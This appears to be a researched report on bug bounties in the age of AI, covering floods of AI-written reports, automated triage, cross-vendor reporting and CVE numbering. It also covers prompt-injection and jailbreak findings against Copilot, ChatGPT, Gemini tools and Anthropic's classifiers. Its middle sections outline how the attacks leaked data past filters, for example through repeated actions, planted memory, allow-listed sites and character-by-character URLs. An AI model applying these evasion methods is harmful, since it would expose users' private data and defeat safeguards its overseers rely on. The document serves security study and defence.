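The clearest figures on how many reports are valid come from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is built into many other products. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining about AI-written reports of invented flaws. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that these reports were no longer a problem. The project was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with some help from AI, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. That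 share was at least as high as in 2024, and close to the one in six of Google's early AI reports that led to a repair.

Staff workload can grow even when the share of valid reports stays the same. If 100 reports contain 15 real vulnerabilities, 200 reports with the same share contain 30, and staff have to reject 170 instead of 85. Rejected reports may also have some value. In one week covered by Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, curl received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability. Stenberg noted that recent reports often described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which still take time to investigate and repair.

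Other accounts from early 2026 are less favourable. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd's experience may differ from curl's because the two attract different people. Someone looking for quick money can run a tool against hundreds of companies on a bounty platform, while curl no longer pays for reports. Lee also found that the growth affected public programmes more than private ones, and that open-source projects received more duplicates because several researchers were running similar tools on the same code.

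The trend extends to platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that HackenProof averaged 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in December 2025. Submissions to its competitor Immunefi rose by 136% over the first nine months of that year from the same period in 2025. Neither figure shows how many of the extra reports were valid.

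Google has also changed its rules in response to AI-written reports, but has not said how many more reports it receives. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, even though it has cut many individual rewards. A programme that expects to pay more in total at lower rates normally also expects more valid reports.

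### How programmes have responded

Some programmes now vet researchers before reviewing their reports. Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne has required people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, though anyone can still report to an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, introduced a minimum reputation score after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. From 19 February, newcomers without a score could no longer report through HackerOne and had to contact the security team another way, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

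A reputation score should reduce careless reports, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to earn a good score. The team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, chose a fee instead. Ng reports that since October researchers have had to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it proves to be a duplicate. The fee discourages people from sending many weak reports and doesn't depend on their past record, but an honest researcher loses money if someone else reported the flaw first.

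#### Automated checking

HackerOne's AI agents now handle nearly half of all reports. They close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates or outside a programme's rules, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts in these simpler cases. According to Ng, HackenProof lets AI triage 70% of reports without human involvement.

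Elastic, a software company, built its own automated system for sorting reports. Kakavas, who developed the system, says it costs $2 a report and, after calibration on 3,300 real reports, matches human decisions 85% of the time. Such an agreement rate can be misleading if most reports are invalid. At curl's rate of confirmed vulnerabilities, a system that rejected every report would agree with the maintainers about 84% of the time. A better measure is how many valid reports the system wrongly closes.

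Elastic handles reports in two separate stages. In the first, an agent analyses the report without running any code. If the agent recommends a test, a separate temporary machine sets up Elastic's product and follows the researcher's steps in an isolated environment. A person then reviews the result. The isolation is important because a dishonest researcher could put a prompt injection in the report the agent reads.

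Even a capable model needs information about the product. Nitu, writing for the software company Splunk, recommends giving it the product's architecture, known false alarms, rules for duplicates and standards of evidence. Splunk leaves the final verdict to people. Similarly, HackerOne's *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes a tool that estimates how likely a report is to be valid and shows the evidence on both sides, but lets the reviewer decide where to look first.

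Automated triage suits some flaws better than others. An agent can often confirm with a single request that a web address exposes a private file. But one failed attempt at a hidden-instruction attack is little evidence that the flaw is absent, so a programme that automates triage for AI products should also automate repeated attempts.

#### Demands for proof

AI has made long, persuasive explanations easy to produce, so Google now wants less explanation and more proof. It says the best reports for its Chrome web browser are concise and contain "only a reproducer" (a file or short program that triggers the flaw) and the files needed to check and route the problem.

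Google's open-source bounty programme introduced a similar requirement. For certain tiers, it requires stronger proof, such as a patch that the project has accepted or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software. InfoWorld reported in March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to the programme, but the Google statement it quotes sets out this narrower requirement, which a researcher who used AI to find a flaw could still meet.

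Requiring proof that a flaw can be triggered every time works well for a file that crashes a browser whenever someone opens it. A prompt injection rarely comes with such proof, and a programme that applied the same standard to AI products would reject many real flaws. The nearest equivalent is a script that sets up a test account, repeats the attack many times and counts the successes.

#### Pauses and public reports

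Some programmes have temporarily stopped taking reports. Paganini writes that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions because it had received too many AI-generated reports. The curl project closed its reporting form and ignored its security email address from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

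The curl project's experience suggests that removing rewards does not necessarily reduce the number of reports. When the project ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that move a mistake and announces a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment. The reports kept coming and got better. They may have improved partly because people who were only after money left, but AI tools also improved during the same months, and many other open-source projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend.

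Since late October the project has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. More serious reports stay private because attackers can read the tracker too. An AI company would find it harder to take jailbreak reports in public, because a report may contain everything someone needs to repeat the attack.

### When several companies share a flaw

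A prompt that defeats one company's model may also work against its competitors' models. Longpre and colleagues met researchers who had found flaws of this kind and did not know where to report them. Often, the researchers needed to fill in a different form for each company.

A report sent to one AI developer rarely reaches the others because the recipient has no general duty to pass it on and may not want to help a competitor. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. The first developer might fix the flaw while the others remain unaware of it. If the researcher then publishes, attackers could learn about the flaw at the same time as the other developers.

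Computer security already has organisations that coordinate reports between companies. One is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the affected suppliers and helps them agree on when to publish. But the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted were often unaware of it.

The FLARE-AI team compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents. The table shows six of them, with FLARE-AI's own form for comparison.

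| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic's systems | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty form | Google's systems | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's systems | No | 4 | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | No | 15 | 53 |
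| AI Incident Database | Any system | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

The survey found five problems. Researchers often didn't know which reporting channels existed. The reporting systems accepted different kinds of flaw and sorted them into incompatible categories. They also collected different information and often left out details needed for triage. For example, only CERT and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said this helps them decide what to deal with first. Organisations rarely passed reports on to each other. Few systems gave guidance on sexual images of children, where it can be illegal even to possess or submit the evidence.

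#### How FLARE-AI passes on a report

With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form and can send the report to several organisations. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the form blocks submission and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which fields appear next.

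The researcher then selects the affected systems and describes the flaw. The software uses these answers to suggest where to send the report. For the invoice email, the list might include the assistant's maker, the company that supplies its model, and CERT. If the attack had already harmed someone, an incident database would also be suitable.

FLARE-AI turns the report into a structured file that other organisations' systems can process automatically. The researcher can just download the file, or choose recipients and have FLARE-AI deliver it through the recipients' software or by email. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

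This removes much of the repeated form-filling, but the researcher still has to know which systems are affected. Someone who has tested only one company's model may leave out four others with the same weakness. Sending details of a dangerous jailbreak to every developer just in case would raise the risk of a leak, because more people would have them.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers' comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. The tests did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. That will depend largely on whether recipients act on the reports, and a company can still decide that a report is outside its scope.

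### Do AI flaws need CVE numbers?

When several companies deal with the same flaw, they need a common name for it. Conventional security uses Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers. Authorised organisations, including many software companies, assign a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability. A customer can look up the number to see which versions of a product are affected and whether to install an update.

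Some AI flaws can receive CVE numbers without difficulty, including conventional flaws in AI products and integration flaws in software that customers install, such as code editors. Longpre and colleagues write that the CVE system has recorded only two flaws related to machine learning, but this appears to be out of date. Pan cites CVE-2025-32711, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. It received a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10.

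CVE numbers are less useful for a service that runs entirely on the developer's computers. Customers usually can't see which version they are using, have nothing to install, and may be unable to reproduce the flaw once the developer has changed the service. Pan reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid for flaws in AI agents in 2025 and chose not to request CVE numbers for several of them, though the article doesn't identify which. Pan considers this defensible if the company has a written policy.

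A public record could still help companies that build products on the same model check whether they have made the same mistake, and help researchers see which attacks others have already reported. If a flaw has no number, a repair made on the developer's own servers may leave no public trace.

Jailbreaks fit the CVE system worst, because a CVE record normally describes a particular weakness in particular versions of a product. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models at different rates, and a small change in wording may make it work again after a fix. Someone would also have to decide which variations share a CVE number, and Google has the same difficulty with duplicate reports.

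FLARE-AI therefore supports more than one catalogue. It can format reports of prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data for a CVE request. It can also format reports for the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection that covers ethical and performance problems as well as security.

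## What bounties have found in AI products

A flaw in an AI service may never receive a CVE number, so the public record of what AI bounties find consists mostly of company totals and researchers' own accounts. These leave little doubt that outsiders find flaws in AI products, but it is harder to tell how many are integration flaws rather than ordinary errors in products that happen to contain a model.

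### Google's AI rewards

Google has published the most figures. It began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 and received more than 140 in the first year. About one in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to reduce the problem. Google paid more than $50,000 for that year's reports, or about $360 per report received and $2,100 per report that led to a change.

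The one-in-six rate was similar to that across Google's other bounties. But a new programme for Google Cloud, which opened in October 2024, grew much faster. By the following March, Google (2025) had triaged more than 400 cloud reports, filed over 200 distinct vulnerabilities and paid more than $500,000. The success rates are not strictly comparable, because Google can file a vulnerability before anyone repairs it. The difference in payouts may be partly because many researchers studying Google's AI products were finding jailbreaks, which were out of scope and earned nothing.

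Google has paid far more per report at its live hacking events, called bugSWAT, where invited researchers attack chosen products. Arghire reports in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* that 38 researchers spent three days on training, exchanging knowledge and hacking at the October 2025 event in Mexico City. The averages below are the payments in Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* and earlier reviews divided by the number of reports.

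| Programme or event | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI rewards, 2023–24 | Over 140 | Over $50,000 | About $360 |
| Earlier live event on language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| AI event, Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Cloud event, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
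| AI, Android and cloud event, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The average report at the Tokyo event earned about 16 times as much as the average report in the first year of AI rewards. Much of the difference probably comes from who took part. Google chooses the people who attend its events, while anyone could report to the ordinary programme, including people who had misunderstood its rules. The cloud event paid about twice as much per report as the Tokyo event, so AI flaws were not the ones Google paid the most for that year.

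Payment totals can also change after an event. Google first put the Mexico City payments at $458,000 and later at $566,000, an increase of 24% for the same 107 reports. Google had presumably not settled every reward when it announced the first figure.

Google paid $17.1 million across all its programmes in 2025. About $890,000 of this, or 5.2%, was for AI flaws, and nearly half of that came from the Tokyo event. The share was much lower in 2024. Payments from the first year of AI rewards and the earlier language-model event would come to only about 1.2% of the $11.8 million Google paid in 2024, even if they were all made that year. In 2025, researchers still earned about four times as much from flaws in the Chrome browser as from AI flaws.

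Press reports differ on how much of the $890,000 came from the dedicated AI programme that Google opened in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* and TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) give $350,000, while heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all $890,000 to the programme.

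SecurityWeek's version is hard to accept because the Tokyo event took place six months before the programme opened, when Google still paid AI rewards through its abuse programme. The other figures fit together better. The $350,000 and Tokyo's $400,000 would leave about $140,000, or about $100,000 using heise online's figure, for AI flaws that researchers reported in other ways during the year.

When the dedicated programme opened, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products. But they had already earned more than $487,000 at the Tokyo event and the earlier language-model event combined, so Google may have left some event payments out of the lower figure.

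The dedicated programme's payments are the best evidence in Google's totals that bounties find integration flaws. Its rules exclude jailbreaks and conventional flaws, so most of its payments are for cases where a model leaks someone's data or acts against them. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, an abstract by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, confirms that the programme covers data theft and "rogue actions" that result from indirect prompt injection. The programme's rewards total $350,000, with a maximum of $30,000 each, so Google must have rewarded at least 12 reports, and probably many more.

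The AI total may also leave out some flaws in AI features. Researchers used logic errors in how Gemini worked on Android phones to get past the lock screen. SecurityWeek lists the rewards for flaws in Gemini on phones under the Android programme.

### Flaws in assistants and agents

At the earlier language-model event, Google paid a bounty for an integration flaw described in a report titled "Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration". Bard was the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. As the title suggests, the attack worked like the invoice email. An attacker's instructions went into the model and private data came out.

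Google names a second report from the event, "We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000". If all $50,000 came from the event, one group of researchers earned more than half of the $87,000.

Outsiders have found several integration flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the no-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Pan cites. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak data its user had access to. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

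Another security company, Varonis, later reported three attacks that did need a click. In each, the attacker put instructions in a link to Copilot, and Copilot treated them as a request from the person who clicked.

Varonis called the first of these attacks Reprompt. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's safeguard against data leaks checked only the initial request, so an attacker could bypass it by having Copilot repeat the action. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server, so the original link didn't reveal what data Copilot would send. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

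The researchers discovered another attack, CoSnitch, largely by talking to Copilot and using its explanations for refusing requests to plan their next attempts. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the resulting link could make Copilot search any email, files and calendar that the victim had connected to it. A malicious web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would remain even after a password change. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft later fixed it on its servers and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

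SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product that Reprompt did not affect. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that it exposed company files and two-step login codes. Microsoft rated it critical and released a fix in June 2026.

Two of Copilot's safeguards failed in that attack, according to an article republished by SoylentNews. One turned Copilot's answers into plain text so that a browser would not load anything from them, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. By then, the browser had already requested an image from a web address that contained the stolen data. The other limited which sites could receive such requests. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the approved list, and the researchers used it to pass the data on.

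SearchLeak therefore combined a prompt injection with more familiar mistakes. Fixing those mistakes, by converting the text earlier or shortening the list of approved sites, requires no knowledge of language models. Such fixes would block this route but leave Copilot just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

The Varonis attacks are good evidence that outsiders can find serious integration flaws with little more than a customer's access. They are weaker evidence for bounties, because it is unclear whether Microsoft paid a bounty for any of them. A security company also gains publicity from a finding like SearchLeak, so it might have looked for the flaw without a reward.

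OpenAI's ChatGPT has had similar problems. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, a variant of the earlier ShadowLeak attack that abused ChatGPT's connections to other companies' apps. A hidden instruction could make ChatGPT leak private data one character at a time by opening a series of web addresses that the attacker had prepared. Each request would look fairly harmless on its own, so a filter that checked for large blocks of private text would probably miss the leak. The attack could also place instructions in ChatGPT's memory to keep itself going.

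ndevtk, a researcher who publishes under that name, gives the rewards for several findings at Google. The largest, $7,500, was for a flaw in Firebase Studio, a tool for writing software in a web browser. An old help page inside the tool ran code that an attacker could put in a link. This is cross-site scripting, a conventional flaw in which an attacker's code runs in a victim's browser as if it came from a trusted site. It needed no AI model.

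The same researcher found an integration flaw in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in AI agent. The editor's secure mode should prevent the agent from running code without permission. In that mode, the agent could still change a project's settings without asking, and some settings made the editor run a program when it restarted. A web page with hidden instructions could therefore get code onto the user's computer while the agent was doing harmless research. The researcher notes that Microsoft's editor, VS Code, asks the user before its agent changes sensitive files.

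The account lists no reward for the Antigravity flaw, which may have earned nothing or may have earned an amount the researcher didn't record. A prompt injection that runs code on someone's computer could do far more damage than the low severity of many AI reports might suggest.

### Microsoft's totals

Microsoft pays more in bounties than Google, but its headline figures do not separate AI flaws from others. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers in its previous bounty year. In the year to June 2026, it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The average was about $7,900 per report, and the highest single reward was $200,000.

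The total from Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's live hacking contest, comes closer to a count of AI findings because the contest concentrates on AI and cloud products. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and $1.6 million in awards for the first contest, which covered Copilot and cloud services. The second paid $2.3 million in 2026, and WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*, a repost of Microsoft's announcement, reports that it found more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI vulnerabilities.

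The second contest received nearly 700 submissions, of which 80, or roughly one in nine, described high-impact flaws. A summary on daily.dev mentions exposed credentials, server-side request forgery and ways for one customer to reach another's data, all of which are conventional kinds of flaw. Some of the other findings may have been prompt injections, but we can't tell how many because the total of 80 includes both cloud and AI flaws.

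### Platform figures

HackerOne handles reports for many companies, so it has more data than any single developer. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes with AI products in scope doubled in two years, and that the number of valid AI vulnerability reports rose by 222%. Both figures come from HackerOne's 2026 research report.

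A 222% rise means about 3.2 times as many valid reports. If both figures cover the same two years, the average programme received about 1.6 times as many as before. Doubling the number of programmes would alone produce a 100% rise, so companies adding AI to their rules could account for a little under half of the growth. The rest could reflect more flaws, more interest from researchers or better tools for finding flaws.

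HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it has a reason to present AI flaws as a growing problem. It also decides what counts as an "AI vulnerability". If the category covers every flaw in an AI product, it would include both an exposed database and an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email. The percentage also doesn't show the starting number, so 222% growth could mean a rise from 100 reports to 322 or from 10,000 to 32,200.

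Bugcrowd (2026) drew on surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 people and found that 82% of hackers use AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. These figures measure how many hackers use AI, not how often they find flaws in AI products.

Penetration tests are a useful comparison because customers pay for them whether or not the testers find anything. In tests by the security company Cobalt, about one in three findings in AI and LLM systems was high-risk, compared with one in eight in other systems. Customers had fixed only 38.4% of the serious AI findings. That rate had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest for any type of system Cobalt tracks. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) attributes the low rate partly to flaws that only the model's supplier can fix.

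Cobalt also sells the service it measures, and its customers choose which systems to test. They may be most likely to order a test for an AI product they already consider dangerous. Still, Cobalt's findings show that salaried testers also rate many AI flaws as serious, which makes it less likely that bounty hunters have exaggerated the risk to earn rewards. AI applications have all the weaknesses of ordinary web applications, so the high-risk findings may not all be specific to AI.

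Cobalt's survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners suggests that much of the harm doesn't come from the flaws that bounties cover. About one in five organisations had confirmed an AI-related incident, and employees' use of unapproved AI tools caused 44% of these incidents. If an accountant pastes confidential figures into a chatbot, for example, the chatbot has no flaw for a bounty hunter to report or its maker to fix.

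### Counting flaws and payments

None of these totals shows what share of existing flaws the bounties found. If researchers report 20 flaws in an assistant, it may have had 25 or 2,000. A falling number of reports could mean that the product has become safer or that researchers have turned to other work.

A company could estimate the missing number by comparing two separate searches. Suppose its red team finds 20 flaws in a product, bounty hunters find 15, and five flaws appear on both lists. The red team has then found a third of the bounty hunters' flaws. If it has also found a third of all the flaws in the product, the total is:

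20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together, the two groups would have found 30 of the estimated 60 flaws. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to find the same easy flaws, and too high if the red team used its inside access to search where outsiders could not. To count the overlap, companies would need to decide when two prompt injections are the same flaw. The published totals do not include the number of flaws that both groups found.

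In Bugcrowd's survey, 65% of respondents had at some point kept a vulnerability to themselves because they lacked a clear way to report it. This may be common with AI products, since few vendors mention AI in their policies.

Changes in scope can raise the number of reports without any change in the products. When Microsoft began to reward important findings outside its usual scope, including some in other companies' code, it received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The number also depends on who can take part and for how long. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty of early 2026, for example, ran for only a month and was open only to people taking part in Zero Day Quest.

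The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of flaws. Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform, received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in the whole of 2025. According to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*, the platform accepted 4,700 of them, 48% more than in the same months of 2025. These reports cover all kinds of systems, but the same caution applies to AI products if researchers examine them with automated tools.

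Payments are also a poor measure of how many flaws exist, because they depend mainly on what an attacker could do with a flaw, whether the technique is new or old. Companies also change how much they pay. Sprague expects routine medium-severity flaws to earn less as AI makes them easier to find, so payments could fall even as people find more flaws.

A paid report does not always lead to a fix. Google paid the researcher ndevtk $500 for reporting a way to disguise the recipient's address in Gmail, but ndevtk labels the issue "WAI" ("working as intended").

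The word "AI" in a bounty report may also refer to the researcher's tools instead of the target. In 2026 a researcher known as Brutecat claimed to have earned more than $500,000 from Google in under three months with the help of an AI system. TechRepublic notes that Google has not confirmed the total, which would exceed the combined earnings of everyone at the Tokyo event. The system tested more than 1,500 of Google's programming interfaces for missing permission checks that would let one user read or change another's data. One of the affected services was an AI product, Vertex AI Search for Commerce, but missing permission checks are a conventional error that could occur in any online service.

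## What bounties for defeating model safeguards have found

Google's AI bounty programme doesn't accept jailbreaks, so its payment totals can't show whether bounties find them. The best evidence on model-behaviour flaws comes from separate campaigns, in which a developer chooses a dangerous subject and pays people to get past the safeguards around it. Anthropic has published detailed results from several campaigns. OpenAI has published the rules of its biology bounties but much less about what they found.

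### Making a jailbreak payable

A developer can avoid most arguments over what counts as a jailbreak by writing a fixed list of questions that the model should refuse, usually five to ten about biological or chemical weapons. A tester earns the top reward for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they would need a method that works reliably on nearly every question and produces specific instructions. The weakness of this standard is that a narrow jailbreak could be enough for a trained chemist, who might be stuck on only one step.

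The developer also needs a way to mark the answers. Anthropic puts each question to a version of its model without safeguards and builds a marking scheme from the details in the replies. Another model scores the answer the tester obtained against this scheme. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

Most of these campaigns admit only selected applicants. Many have a deadline or end when the developer replaces the model.

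### Anthropic's first bounty

The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers, and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours and may be too high because it relies partly on testers' own reports of their time.

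The testers tried to get the model to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many it answered. Anthropic usually told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports.

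Testers found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000 for what they did find. The bounty was meant for flaws in model behaviour, but it also uncovered an ordinary software error. The system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged it. This error had helped one tester whose report looked like a universal jailbreak at first.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. This qualifies the result, because it is easier to block dangerous questions if the system can also block a large share of harmless ones.

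### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The company's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out anyone who failed it.

Four participants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the method required the participant to supply parts of an answer and needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods too specific to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

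Several differences could explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the earlier bounty didn't. By then, Anthropic had developed a version of the safeguard that added only 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The company probably used that version in the demonstration, so participants would have faced a less cautious system. They also had eight questions instead of ten, on a narrower subject.

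The grader probably helped participants too, because they learned at once whether an answer was good enough. Testers in the first bounty generally got feedback on one submission before their final attempt. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such help and might have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

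Prize money may also have mattered. Anthropic launched the demonstration without a prize, then on the third day offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal method.

### Later rounds

Anthropic has kept running bounties since then. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it announced a round on classifiers it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that outside testers attacked in such programmes, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In that study, a "high-risk" flaw is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

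| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger second check for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
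| Production system, with a first check based on the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

These rounds are the clearest evidence that bounties can find serious flaws in model behaviour. Testers found 21 high-risk flaws, including five that got the model to answer every question. The findings helped Anthropic improve its defences. Additional testing of the earlier design exposed two classes of attack that it handled badly, so the company built the second system to deal with them.

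Anthropic's accounts of the earlier design don't quite match. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak, probably the one from the public demonstration, while Cunningham and colleagues count four attacks that got the model to answer every question. The two figures may refer to different versions of the classifiers.

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, but testers found only one, which is too few for a precise comparison. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7 high-risk flaws, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the third system's rate, the expected number is only 1.7, so there is hardly any evidence that the production system is better than that one.

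Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the questions, gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, and shifted rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. An answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail could earn an extra 5%. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier and more profitable to find, so the lower rates probably don't result from a test that was easier on the defences.

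By March 2026, Anthropic had a permanent programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer Anthropic's biology questions. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to its latest model and classifiers, and also uses their attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them.

#### Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

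The limits of a bounty for universal jailbreaks became clear when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. External bounty testers had spent more than 1,000 hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

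Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could produce the same results, and that the jailbreak had only made Fable 5 do harmless work that its classifiers block as a precaution. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more legitimate programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

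*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI security company 0DIN found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The equivalent figures were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This suggests considerable progress against known attacks, but the figures come from a company that sells its knowledge of such attacks, and they don't show how well Fable 5 would resist new ones.

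None of this contradicts the bounty's result, since nobody had shown that any of these methods was universal. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic also rejected a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards, saying that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only general, public information. A company that pays only for universal jailbreaks can truthfully say it knows of none, even while narrower ones circulate and a government considers one of them serious enough to act on.

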